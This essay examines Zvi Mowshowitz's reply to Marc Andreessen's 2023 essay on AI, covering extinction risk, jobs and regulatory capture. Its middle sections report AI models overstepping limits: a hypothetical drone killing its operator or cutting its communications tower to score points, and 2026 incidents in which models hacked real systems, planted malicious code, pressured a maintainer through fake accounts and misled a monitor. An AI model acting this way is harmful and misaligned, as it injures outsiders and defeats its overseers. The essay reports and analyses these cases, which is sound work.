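# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

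## Andreessen's essay and what Mowshowitz published in reply

The American investor Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World* on 6 June 2023. He argues that artificial intelligence will improve nearly everything people care about, and that the fear of it is a moral panic. Two days later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who regards human extinction from AI as a serious danger, dismissed the essay's arguments in a single paragraph. The following week he published "The Dial of Progress", an essay about why someone as able as Andreessen would argue that way. Mowshowitz had drafted answers to Andreessen's points but deleted them, and neither of his published responses goes through the points in turn.

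Andreessen co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and is now a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley. He has a financial stake in AI. He ends his essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can, and in April 2026 a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) appeared beside his post "Investing in Cognition", about a company that makes AI coding tools. Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering. Since early 2023, he has written a long weekly digest of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, with commentary on notable statements by others.

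### What Andreessen argued

Andreessen had a political reason for writing the essay. He told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*. In his introduction to Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, Thompson said he generally agreed with the new essay and ranked it with two earlier ones that had made Andreessen something of a public intellectual.

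Andreessen starts from the social science finding that more intelligent people do better at almost everything, from school and income to health, parenting and life satisfaction. He says intelligence also built civilisation and raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Because AI adds to the intelligence available to everyone, he expects it to improve all of these outcomes further. He predicts that every child will have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate ...", every adult a coach, and every scientist a collaborator. He also expects productivity growth to accelerate, wages to rise with it, and fewer people to die in wars because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer blunders. He mentions curing all diseases and travelling to other stars, and calls the development of AI "a moral obligation".

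The argument is weakest where it moves from the benefits of being a smarter individual to the benefits of making intelligence widely available. Studies of intelligence compare people within a society; they don't show what happens when everyone in it, including fraudsters and armies, gets the same boost at once. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who wrote marginal notes on a copy of the essay, objected that Andreessen credits intelligence with science and medicine but leaves out weapons. Jacobs also argued that states that go to war usually mean to kill people, and that better information may help them kill more.

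Andreessen explains the fear of AI by arguing that every important new technology, from electric light to the internet, has set off a panic. He cites Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old examples. He concedes that many new technologies have done harm, and that a panic may inflate "a legitimate concern". But if a panic can form around a real danger, the history of panics can't show whether the danger from AI is real, so his argument depends on his replies to the particular fears. He also offers a political explanation, borrowed from the history of Prohibition, in which sincere reformers (the "Baptists") give cover to companies that profit from regulation (the "bootleggers").

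Andreessen first takes up the fear that AI will kill everyone. He calls it a category error, arguing that software is not alive and wants nothing. He then spends more words on the people who hold this fear, whom he compares to a doomsday cult, than on the fear itself.

Andreessen next addresses the worry that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation, drawing on what he saw of the fights over social media. He grants that every country outlaws some speech and that any platform will restrict some content. But he thinks restrictions will inevitably expand once a framework for them exists, because officials and activists demand more. He expects the stakes to be higher with AI, because it will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". This is a large claim, and it fits poorly with his opening description of AI as a computer program like any other. He also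 argues that restricting AI's output would be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent, but doesn't examine how much damage AI-generated falsehoods would do.

Andreessen also confuses the terms. He says that people who feared extinction spoke of "AI safety", and that "alignment" came from people worried about offensive output. But people worried about extinction had long ordinarily used "alignment" to mean the problem of controlling systems smarter than humans, and Mowshowitz's *AI #15* (2023), the weekly digest published two days after the essay, uses it in that sense.

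Andreessen is confident that AI will not cause mass unemployment. He thinks this fear rests on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work, and he predicts record growth in jobs and wages.

Andreessen treats the fear that the owners of AI will take all the gains as an old mistake of Marx's. He argues that a company earns most by selling to the largest possible market, so prices fall until everyone can afford the product. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and used the proceeds to build cheaper models, and in 2023 anyone could use Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard for free. He says customers end up with most of the value. The argument requires competition, and he states the condition that AI companies "have to function in a free market". It is more about access than income. Everyone could have cheap AI while wages shrank as a share of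 the economy, so his reply on inequality depends heavily on his reply on jobs. He blames existing inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks government keeps new technology out.

Andreessen largely concedes one fear, that bad people will use AI to do bad things. He says there is "no question" that it will make life easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He still opposes a ban because, he argues, AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn to build from free courses, and stopping its spread would take something like a world government that monitors every computer. He knows of no proposed misuse that isn't already a crime, so he would rather have the authorities enforce existing law. He also wants defenders to use the same tools as attackers. For instance, cryptographic signatures could mark genuine videos, and AI could help with cyberdefence and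 defence against disease.

Andreessen includes bioweapons in his own list of crimes, but his remedy looks weak against them. Prosecution after a successful biological attack doesn't help the people it killed, so protection depends almost entirely on defenders keeping up with attackers. The only reason he gives to expect this is that both sides would have AI. That may be enough for forged videos, but it is much less obviously enough for a pathogen, where a defender has to make and distribute a vaccine while the attacker needs to succeed only once.

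Andreessen thinks the greatest danger is that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not. He says Beijing aims to use AI for authoritarian control of its population, and he expects it to export this approach through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and apps such as TikTok. In response, he proposes Ronald Reagan's approach to the Cold War, "We win, they lose."

Andreessen ends with a short programme:

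- Large AI companies and start-ups should build "as fast and aggressively as they can".
- Government should not let the large companies achieve regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by the firms they govern, and should give start-ups no assistance either.
- Open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, should face no regulatory barriers whatsoever.
- Governments and companies should work together on defences against misuse, and on wider problems such as disease and climate.
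- The private sector, the scientific establishment and governments should put their full power behind Western dominance in AI.

Andreessen's proposal that the government drive the AI industry to world dominance fits badly with his proposal that it give start-ups no help, and he doesn't explain how it could do both.

### The May statement and Tyler Cowen's objection

Mowshowitz addressed Andreessen's essay only together with a post by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen was writing about a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. In it, the center called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

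Extinction risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Writers on the subject had more often used "existential risk", a broader term that also covers futures where people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have achieved. In *AI #15* Mowshowitz preferred "extinction", which he thought was perhaps slightly less accurate but much easier for most people to understand. He hadn't yet decided whether to switch to it everywhere.

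The sentence carried weight because its signatories included leaders of the biggest AI laboratories, founders of the field and hundreds of academics. Mowshowitz thought it a very good sentence because it removed a stock reply. When the commentator Lakshya Jain wrote on 2 June that such warnings generally came from people with no experience of engineering AI, Alyssa Vance answered by pointing to the list of signatories. But when the Center followed up with proposals on legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and human oversight, Mowshowitz complained that they addressed everyday harms more than extinction.

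Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog Marginal Revolution, disagreed and called the sentence "a mistake from all points of view except perhaps that of the accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Mowshowitz replied with rhetorical questions. He asked whether Cowen believes that the danger grows when the leading companies admit to it together or when the public hears more about it, whether the organisers should have looked for car dealers in Republican districts, and whether Cowen thinks the present course of AI carries no extinction risk.

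These are an opponent's paraphrases, and they probably make Cowen sound sillier than he was. The jab about car dealers seems to have a serious point, that Congress may care less about scientists and executives than about business owners back home. It is also fair to ask whether a public warning produces useful rules or merely alarm, and Mowshowitz's own disappointment with the Center's follow-up proposals gives that doubt some support. Mowshowitz didn't pursue any of this. He wrote that he could make no sense of Cowen's arguments "on the object level", meaning as claims about the world, and that he had a theory of what was going on "as part of a larger pattern".

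### What Mowshowitz published

*AI #15* appeared on 8 June 2023, the day after wildfire smoke turned the sky over New York orange. Mowshowitz opened by saying that he couldn't think fully straight and would go with what he had. He then explained the subtitle, "The Principle of Charity", which refers to the rule of reading other people's arguments in their most reasonable form. He said that two people he greatly respected, and trusted to want good things for the world, had written posts with "remarkably terrible" arguments. He had written detailed responses, but deleted them after deciding that they were "completely missing the point". He promised to explain the following week what he thought was behind the posts. He named no one in that passage, but later in the post he linked the promised explanation to Cowen and Andreessen.

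Mowshowitz gives his verdict on Andreessen near the end, in a section on people who are not worried about AI killing everyone. He writes that Andreessen's one worry is that AI might not move forward quickly enough on all fronts. He takes the essay and the reaction to it as proof that the era of name-calling is not over. He finds the arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor given the author", but gives no example of a poor argument. He says he sympathises deeply with the motives he suspects Andreessen has, but not with the method. For more substantive criticism, he refers readers to Sherjil Ozair, who had called the piece "Cargo Cult Optimism", and to Paul Crowley, who had supplied the word Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent holds a view instead of showing that the view is wrong.

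The rest of the issue suggests that Mowshowitz wasn't just short of time or clean air. It runs to many thousands of words, and in the same section he argues at some length with the writer Mike Solana, who thought that nearly everyone professing to fear extinction was lying. He also responds to Noah Giansiracusa, who had portrayed the AI warnings as an attempt by effective altruists, a philanthropic movement, to repair their reputation after the disgrace of their donor Sam Bankman-Fried. Mowshowitz gives Andreessen no such factual rebuttal, but he answers Giansiracusa by pointing out that AI had already been one of the movement's main causes for many years.

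Elsewhere in the issue, Mowshowitz says he would love to hear better arguments that the risk is very low. Andreessen had offered arguments for that view, however weak, and Mowshowitz chose to dismiss them without showing where they fail. That doesn't help undecided readers see what is wrong with them.

"The Dial of Progress" followed on 13 June. In it, Mowshowitz theorizes that Andreessen and Cowen believe public debate can only turn all technological progress up or down together, and that they argue accordingly. In his weekly digest two days later, he said more about why he had deleted the earlier draft. He would have found a point-by-point rebuttal extremely hard to write without ranting, and he saw no use in countering arguments if their author wasn't offering them as sound and true. His case for the deletion therefore depends on his theory, because if Andreessen meant what he wrote, the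 arguments deserved answers.

The same digest pointed readers to a rebuttal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had gone through the essay claim by claim, more politely than Mowshowitz thought he could have managed himself. Mowshowitz thought that some of Patel's replies missed and that Patel had overlooked some obvious ones, but that the good ones exposed contradictions among Andreessen's claims. He didn't say which replies were good, so his endorsement is no substitute for the draft he discarded. Andreessen blocked Patel on Twitter soon afterwards. In the digest's other reference to Andreessen, Mowshowitz joked that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had praised "Web3" (internet services built on cryptocurrency technology) to please Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz.

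"The Dial of Progress" drew a long comment thread, mostly about mass movements, arms races and whether politics really has only one dial. On 27 June, Russ Roberts recorded an interview with Mowshowitz for the economics podcast EconTalk that covered the dial theory, among other subjects. By the first week of July, the lead item in Mowshowitz's weekly digest was OpenAI's new team for aligning superhuman AI.

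## Whether an AI could threaten human survival

The argument Andreessen relies on to dismiss extinction risk takes up two short paragraphs of his essay. Its steps are roughly these:

1. An AI could decide to kill humanity only if it wanted to.
2. Wanting belongs to living beings, which billions of years of evolution have primed to fight for survival.
3. AI isn't alive. It is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control.
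4. So the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone is a category error, because it ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have.

He adds that an AI is no more going to come alive than a toaster is.

The disagreement is mostly about what "want" means. If it means a felt desire, Andreessen may well be right that AI has none. But people also use the word for a pattern of behaviour. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it picks moves that lead towards checkmate, and an opponent has to outplay it to stop it. The danger that worries Mowshowitz requires only this second kind of wanting. A system that is very good at reaching an objective can do great harm if the objective leaves out something people need, whether or not the system is alive.

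The claim that people control AI is itself the point in dispute, and Dwarkesh Patel attacked it directly in his rebuttal. He noted that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology didn't want to release a pandemic. The Wuhan example assumes that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is contested, but Chernobyl is enough to support his point. The reactor had no goals, and its builders owned it and meant well, yet it still killed people. Patel also stressed that AI is potentially more powerful than any human. His argument needs this claim because a reactor doesn't work around the people trying to shut it down, and an accident that people can contain falls far short of extinction.

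Alan Jacobs noticed that Andreessen's description of AI changes depending on what he is arguing. Andreessen calls AI infinitely patient and compassionate when he discusses tutoring, but says it is only code and wants nothing when he discusses danger. He could reply that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves, not what it feels. That seems fair, but an AI's behaviour could then also be called "hostile", even if the AI wants nothing.

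Andreessen could have argued more modestly that the AI of 2023 was a set of statistical models, that nothing showed these models were on a path to escaping human control, and that governments shouldn't regulate imagined machines. That argument would have been reasonable in 2023. But it depends on evidence, which can change, whereas a category error would remain one whatever engineers built later.

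Andreessen seems to have kept to the stronger version. Three weeks after the essay, he debated the writer and podcaster Sam Harris on topics including the significance of evolution, the alignment problem and the current state of language models (Harris, 2023, *Debating the Future of AI*). The next day Fortune (2023) quoted Andreessen as saying that AI is "just" a "technical development". He granted that it may be the most powerful technology anyone has invented, but said it still only responds to prompts.

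### Is it Bulverism?

The charge of Bulverism, which Mowshowitz repeated with approval in *AI #15*, came from an exchange between Paul Crowley and the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had noticed that Andreessen didn't seem to have an actual argument against extinction risk. An investor at the venture firm Point Nine came close to the same view in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. The investor agreed with everything Andreessen says about the benefits of AI, but found only one sentence in his essay on the danger itself, the one about AI not being alive.

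The charge of Bulverism is partly unfair. A Bulverist, in Lewis's sense, assumes that a view is wrong and goes straight to explaining the error. Andreessen offers a reason first, even if it is a bad one. Before he discusses extinction, he writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that the arguments deserve consideration on their merits. He then argues that the fear is a category error and objects that it is untestable. He turns to motives only afterward, and says he would not normally do so.

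But Andreessen soon turns mostly to explaining why people voice this fear. He suggests that alarmed AI builders are claiming credit for the importance of their work, and quotes John von Neumann's jibe at Robert Oppenheimer that some people "confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". He says others are paid to be alarmed. Then he compares the whole movement to a millenarian cult, adding his own glosses to a Wikipedia definition. He says its members sound so extreme because they have whipped themselves into a frenzy, not because they have secret knowledge. Here he does substitute psychology for a rebuttal, since a cult can be right about a danger and its members' zeal is no evidence either way.

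Jacobs's criticism of Andreessen carries weight because he agrees with Andreessen's conclusion. He sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he still thought Andreessen had shouted about cults instead of answering the question. Mowshowitz is in a weak position to make the same criticism, since his own main response to Andreessen was a theory of why Andreessen wrote as he did.

### The drone that never flew

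A better reply to the category-error argument appeared elsewhere in the same issue of *AI #15*, in a story that turned out to be false. Vice had reported that the US Air Force ran a simulated test in which an AI drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator could forbid a strike. The drone supposedly learned to kill the operator, whose vetoes kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

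No such simulation took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described it as a real event, using phrases like "we were training it in simulation". He later said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. Mowshowitz found it hard to believe that Hamilton had misspoken rather than lied. Mowshowitz had left the story out of the previous week's digest because it was too perfect an illustration, but he admitted that he had still underestimated the chance that someone had made it up.

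It is still useful as a thought experiment because the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose, with numbers invented here for illustration, that the drone gets 10 points for destroying each of ten sites, and that the operator forbids strikes on four of them. The drone's trainers later add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator.

| What the drone does | Points at first | Points with the penalty |
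|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 |
| Destroys the tower, then destroys all ten sites | 100 | 100 |

Training by trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour scores best. At first that is killing the operator or cutting the link. The penalty makes killing the operator score worse than obeying, but it doesn't discourage the drone from destroying the tower. The penalty also stops working when more points are available: with twenty sites and eight vetoes, obedience earns 120 points and killing the operator earns 150, even after the penalty. The drone doesn't need to be alive, hate anyone or care about its own survival to act this way, because the operator's vetoes keep it from scoring points.

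The obvious objection is that nobody competent would write such rules. One person arguing about the story online said the drone's goal should be to find targets, with a human giving the order to fire. Mowshowitz answered that you would still care whether the drone hit anything. If you reward finding alone, you also reward a drone that finds its target too late or misses the shot. He thought a great deal depends on whether the operator must approve each strike or can only veto it. He has a point, because a drone that can't fire without approval gains no points by killing the operator. It would also gain none by doing so if forbidden targets scored no points.

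So this problem has a fix, and the case for worry has to be that designers won't think of every such fix in advance. A list that Mowshowitz pointed to, kept by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, gives some support for that. It records real cases of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the letter of its objective in a way its designers didn't intend. These cases make the drone's behaviour believable, but they don't show that such behaviour would ever become impossible for people to stop.

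### The argument from selection

Another reply to Andreessen's appeal to evolution is an argument Mowshowitz took from a Time article by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks argued that competition among AI systems will work like natural selection, making them harder to steer, favouring selfish behaviour and building in habits of self-preservation. In *AI #15* Mowshowitz put the argument more simply, saying that anyone less fit who wants to stick around should beware when something fitter enters the system. He also advised scepticism towards any detail that seems likely to hold back the inevitable.

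This seriously weakens the premise about billions of years of evolution. Selection needs only variation, copying and unequal success, and AI models already have all of these. Companies build many versions, keep the ones that perform well and drop the rest. If survival instincts come from selection, AI could acquire something similar without evolving as animals did.

Selection is a much less convincing argument for extinction. For now people do the selecting, which can produce obedience, as it did in dogs. Customers mostly don't want an assistant that resists being switched off. Less fit species also often survive for a very long time beside fitter ones, in places the fitter ones don't need. Mowshowitz would presumably say that people won't stay in charge of the selecting once AI systems run most of the economy, but that step needs an argument, and calling the outcome inevitable isn't one.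 The economist Robin Hanson instead asked why anyone should fear evolution in AI especially, since it made everything on Earth. Mowshowitz replied that the result would lack humans, and that he, unlike Hanson, was not fine with that.

### What AI models did in 2026

In 2023 the evidence consisted mostly of thought experiments and anecdotes. Mowshowitz mentioned an anecdote from Dan Neidle, who had set an AI agent to look for people marketing tax avoidance schemes and reported that it tried, unprompted, to send a list of them to the authorities. The attempt failed because the agent used an interface that Twitter had already closed.

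The evidence is now much better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models made by Anthropic, a leading AI company, broke into real outside systems during tests. In each test, the model was given a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no human stepped in between the model's actions, so "responds to prompts" no longer describes such models well.

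The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. It published malicious software in a public repository used by programmers worldwide, then used credentials from one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, but Anthropic no longer accepts those statements without question. When researchers reran the episode with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, correctly identified its target as a real company and attacked anyway, assuming the exercise covered it. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead far less often.

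The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says the incident caused no real-world harm.

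AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, so one company's mistake can't explain the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against the idea that software must be alive to pursue an objective at other people's expense. Part of Andreessen's view still holds, though. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between models and no attempt to evade oversight. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the facts of the cases fit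 it. Nothing in them looks like a machine that developed "a mind of its own" and turned on its makers. They look more like the drone case, since someone assigned the task and outsiders got in the way of it.

That is still very far from extinction. To kill everyone, an AI would have to keep going against determined opposition from governments and armies, and have the means to kill billions of people. None of these studies tested for anything like that. The trend in behaviour is also mildly encouraging. In a recreation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer Anthropic models did so about 30% of the time. But these results come from models that people can still switch off, so they don't settle whether alignment techniques will work on systems smarter than humans. Mowshowitz would probably not find them reassuring. He wrote in *AI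 #15* that he expected most if not all current techniques to fail on such systems, when people need them, although he allowed that he might be wrong.

### Can anyone test the fear?

Andreessen's second argument is that the fear of extinction is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how we would know that we were entering a danger zone. He says that believers mostly answer, "You can't prove it won't happen!"

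These are good questions, and in 2023 the answers were often weak. Crowley had asked people online what a blog post or video would have to show to convince them that an AI now had agency, and Mowshowitz thought almost all the replies were poor. Mowshowitz took a middle position on the burden of proof. He thought that in some key places in alignment, people should treat a system as unsafe until someone proves it safe, but that those who want this rule have to persuade others of it.

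Still, the demand is too strict if it means testing extinction itself. Nobody can run that experiment or a trial of full-scale nuclear war, yet people reason about nuclear war from the parts they can study. Andreessen doesn't hold his own forecasts to the standard either. He writes that technology doesn't destroy jobs "and never will", without saying what would change his mind.

Researchers have since made many of the parts testable. AISI has published tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves without help and whether they can break out of the sealed environments that testers run them in. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, checked whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working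 as coding assistants, and found no confirmed case.

The leading AI companies have also tried to say directly where the danger zone begins by adopting capability thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold, for instance in its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, is supposed to get stronger safeguards. But the companies largely set the thresholds themselves and judge when a model has crossed them.

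The tests also miss problems. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as what it later found in Mythos 5. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no legitimate solution. One of its automated monitors later processed the record of the incident and failed to flag it, because the model's repeated statements that nothing was real misled the monitor too. A bad result in such a test is therefore more informative than a good one. Andreessen's question about falsification is still only half answered. Researchers can now say what would make them more worried, but they haven't agreed on a result that would show the risk is negligible.

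## Jobs, growth and who gains from AI regulation

Andreessen is more convincing on jobs than on extinction. Even Jacobs, who disliked most of the essay, welcomed one page on which he thought Andreessen was "actually addressing the question". Mowshowitz also agreed with Andreessen more on jobs than on extinction. Both expected AI to speed up economic growth, but Mowshowitz also expected AI to eventually do most of the jobs it could do.

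### From lower prices to new jobs

Andreessen notes that people feared outsourcing in the 2000s and automation in the 2010s, yet by late 2019 the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before. He attributes the recurring fear to the lump-of-labour fallacy. In his account, a machine lets a firm produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the savings on other things, and firms hire people to make them. Wages also rise, because workers with better tools produce more, and employers who won't pay for that will lose them to employers who will.

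In an invented example, 100 workers each earn $100 a day. Sixty make one shirt a day each, and the other 40 provide everything else. Labour is the only cost, so a shirt sells for $100. Then a machine that costs almost nothing doubles what each shirtmaker can produce. Competition brings the price down to $50, and 30 workers can now make the 60 shirts people want each day.

The 30 people out of work can find new jobs, though someone who commits the lump-of-labour fallacy would assume they are out of work for good. The town now needs only $3,000 a day for its shirts, not $6,000. If it spends the other $3,000 on private tutoring at $100 a day, that pays for 30 tutors. Everyone then has a job again, and a day's wage buys two shirts instead of one. But the money saved on shirts is exactly what the 30 shirtmakers used to earn, so the town has to keep its total spending up while they change jobs.

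Now suppose that AI can also do the tutoring, for $20 a day. Total spending stays at $10,000 a day throughout.

| Each day | Before the machine | Machine, human tutors | Machine, AI tutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts made | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Days of tutoring | 0 | 30 | 150 |
| People earning $100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Income of workers | $10,000 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Income of AI's owners and suppliers | $0 | $0 | $3,000 |

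Most of Andreessen's chain still holds. Prices fall, demand rises, and the town gets five times as much tutoring as it did from people. But the step from new production to new jobs for people fails. A former shirtmaker can win tutoring work only by charging $20 or less, which buys less than half a shirt. The argument about wages fails too, because no employer will pay a tutor more than the AI costs.

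Andreessen considers the case where machines replace all existing human labour. He says prices would drop to almost nothing and entrepreneurs would hire "as many people and AI as they could" to meet the new demand. If AI then took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. But this doesn't help workers if AI can do the new jobs as soon as they appear, and he gives no reason why it couldn't.

His point about prices is better. If AI could also make shirts for $10, a wage of $20 would buy two of them, as many as a human tutor could afford in the good case. So displaced workers end up poorer only if their pay falls faster than the prices of what they need. Shirts might get cheap enough, but housing might not, because it needs land and AI can't make more of that.

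### Comparative advantage and the horses

Economists have a better reply than Andreessen's in the principle of comparative advantage. Suppose an AI machine can do either five days' worth of tutoring or $1,000 worth of research in one day. Each day's worth of tutoring then costs its owner $200 of research. A human tutor who charges $100 a day is cheaper, and so keeps the job despite being worse than the machine at everything.

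This depends on AI being scarce. If companies keep building machines until the valuable research runs out, owners give up nothing by using the extra ones for tutoring, and the price falls back to $20. The blog post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* states the same condition. People might keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, if something limits the supply of AI without also limiting people.

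Horses presumably had some comparative advantage over engines, but they lost their work anyway and their population collapsed. Tabarrok (2025) took up this objection in *What About The Horses?* after arguing that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would not make human labour worthless. He reports that Mowshowitz basically accepted the literal claim but thought such AI might well reduce the value of labour. That distinction seems right, because comparative advantage means there will be something useful for a person to do but doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover food and rent.

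### What Mowshowitz expected in 2023

In *AI #15* Mowshowitz thought Tom Davidson, who had predicted that AI would accelerate growth, was understating the case. He said forecasts of minimal impact "simply do not make physical sense", and he criticised the economist Paul Krugman for projecting only small effects from language models over the next decade. But he questioned one paper's claim that programmers' output in Italy fell by half for two days when the country banned ChatGPT. He noted that this would mean ChatGPT had been doubling their output, and suggested checking whether Italian programmers had sped up as they adopted it.

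On jobs, Mowshowitz was responding to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argued that power and status decide which jobs disappear. American car dealers, for example, survived the internet because the law protects them. Mowshowitz answered that winning protection is the real work in such jobs, and AI probably can't do that better. Otherwise he expected "a very high correlation" between AI being able to do a job and AI ending up with it, although the content of jobs would shift. Copywriters were already losing work to free and often terrible machine text. He expected that text to replace copy that nobody had been reading anyway, but not copy that readers cared about.

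These predictions cover which tasks AI will take, but not where the displaced copywriters will go or what they will earn, so they don't refute Andreessen's main argument.

Mowshowitz was enthusiastic about AI's benefits. On EconTalk (2023) he said he was "substantially more productive" than he would have been a few months earlier, because a chatbot could find references and explain papers for him. He also thought excessive caution about self-driving cars was wasting enormous economic value. In *AI #165* (2026), he covered an early trial of a pancreatic cancer vaccine and was at least as worried that the FDA would block the vaccine as that it wouldn't work.

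### What happened to jobs by 2026

There was no mass unemployment by the spring of 2026. The US unemployment rate was 4.3% in March, compared with 4.4% six years earlier, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta, Microsoft and other technology companies were cutting staff and naming AI as the reason, but the column suggested that they might be reversing excessive hiring and telling investors what they wanted to hear. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, found similar scepticism among economists and industry leaders. It also cited human resources executives who saw AI's effects more in merged roles and reduced hiring than in layoffs.

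Andreessen's firm treated such figures as vindication. In May, George (2026), in *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, restated the lump-of-labour argument for Andreessen Horowitz. The firm has an interest in the conclusion, but the research it cites comes from others:

- In surveys in an Atlanta Federal Reserve paper, more than 90% of firms on average reported no impact from AI over three years.
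- A Census Bureau paper found that only about 5% of firms using AI reported any effect on headcount, with increases about as common as decreases.
- The Yale Budget Lab described a labour market that was largely stable.

a16z concedes one exception. Researchers at Stanford, the Dallas Federal Reserve and the Census Bureau all found, to varying degrees, that entry-level jobs highly exposed to AI had become harder to get. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* gives the Stanford figure as a 13% decline in the most exposed early-career jobs. The firm replies that young software engineers seem to be recovering. Youth unemployment has fallen too, but according to Fortune (2026), the economist Torsten Slok attributes this to graduates starting companies. That is good news of a kind, though it doesn't mean that law and accounting firms are hiring juniors again.

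The most alarming forecasts have softened as well. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans", which is the assumption behind the last column of the table. By May he was putting more weight on automation as a way to multiply output, according to a July article in Fortune (2026). His original forecast runs to 2030, so he could still be right.

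This evidence supports Andreessen on the first three years after his essay, but it is much less informative about what happens once AI can do the new jobs too. Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that findings from current data are necessarily weak signals about the future. The historical examples have the same limit. Payrolls at US travel agencies have halved since 2000, and a16z notes that the agents who stayed now earn 99% of the average wage, up from 87%, while those who left found other work. They could because the software that replaced them couldn't also do their next jobs. Farming changed even more slowly. Its share of American employment took most of a century to fall from about a third to 2%, and a change that took ten years would be much harder on the people living through it.

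### Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also has a theory about why the heads of AI companies call for rules. He took it from the economist Bruce Yandle, who published it in 1983 while executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalled joining a federal council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that companies didn't always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them.

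Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted them because they shut down the legal competition for a day, and regulators were content because a simple closing rule is easy to administer. The Baptists supplied a public reason for the laws that the bootleggers could never offer. Yandle used the model to explain why inefficient rules are adopted and why they are so hard to remove. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called it a "perhaps novel but crude theory".

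Andreessen sets the story in Prohibition and casts AI chief executives as the bootleggers. He says they would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from competition by start-ups and open-source software. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* (Confino, 2023) quotes him a month later describing a market in which a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people". A spokesperson for his firm declined to say which companies he meant. Several technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, had testified to Congress that May, and many of them went on to call for regulation.

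A large company can plausibly gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its rivals more. If complying with a licensing rule costs $10 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, but the expense may keep a start-up from opening.

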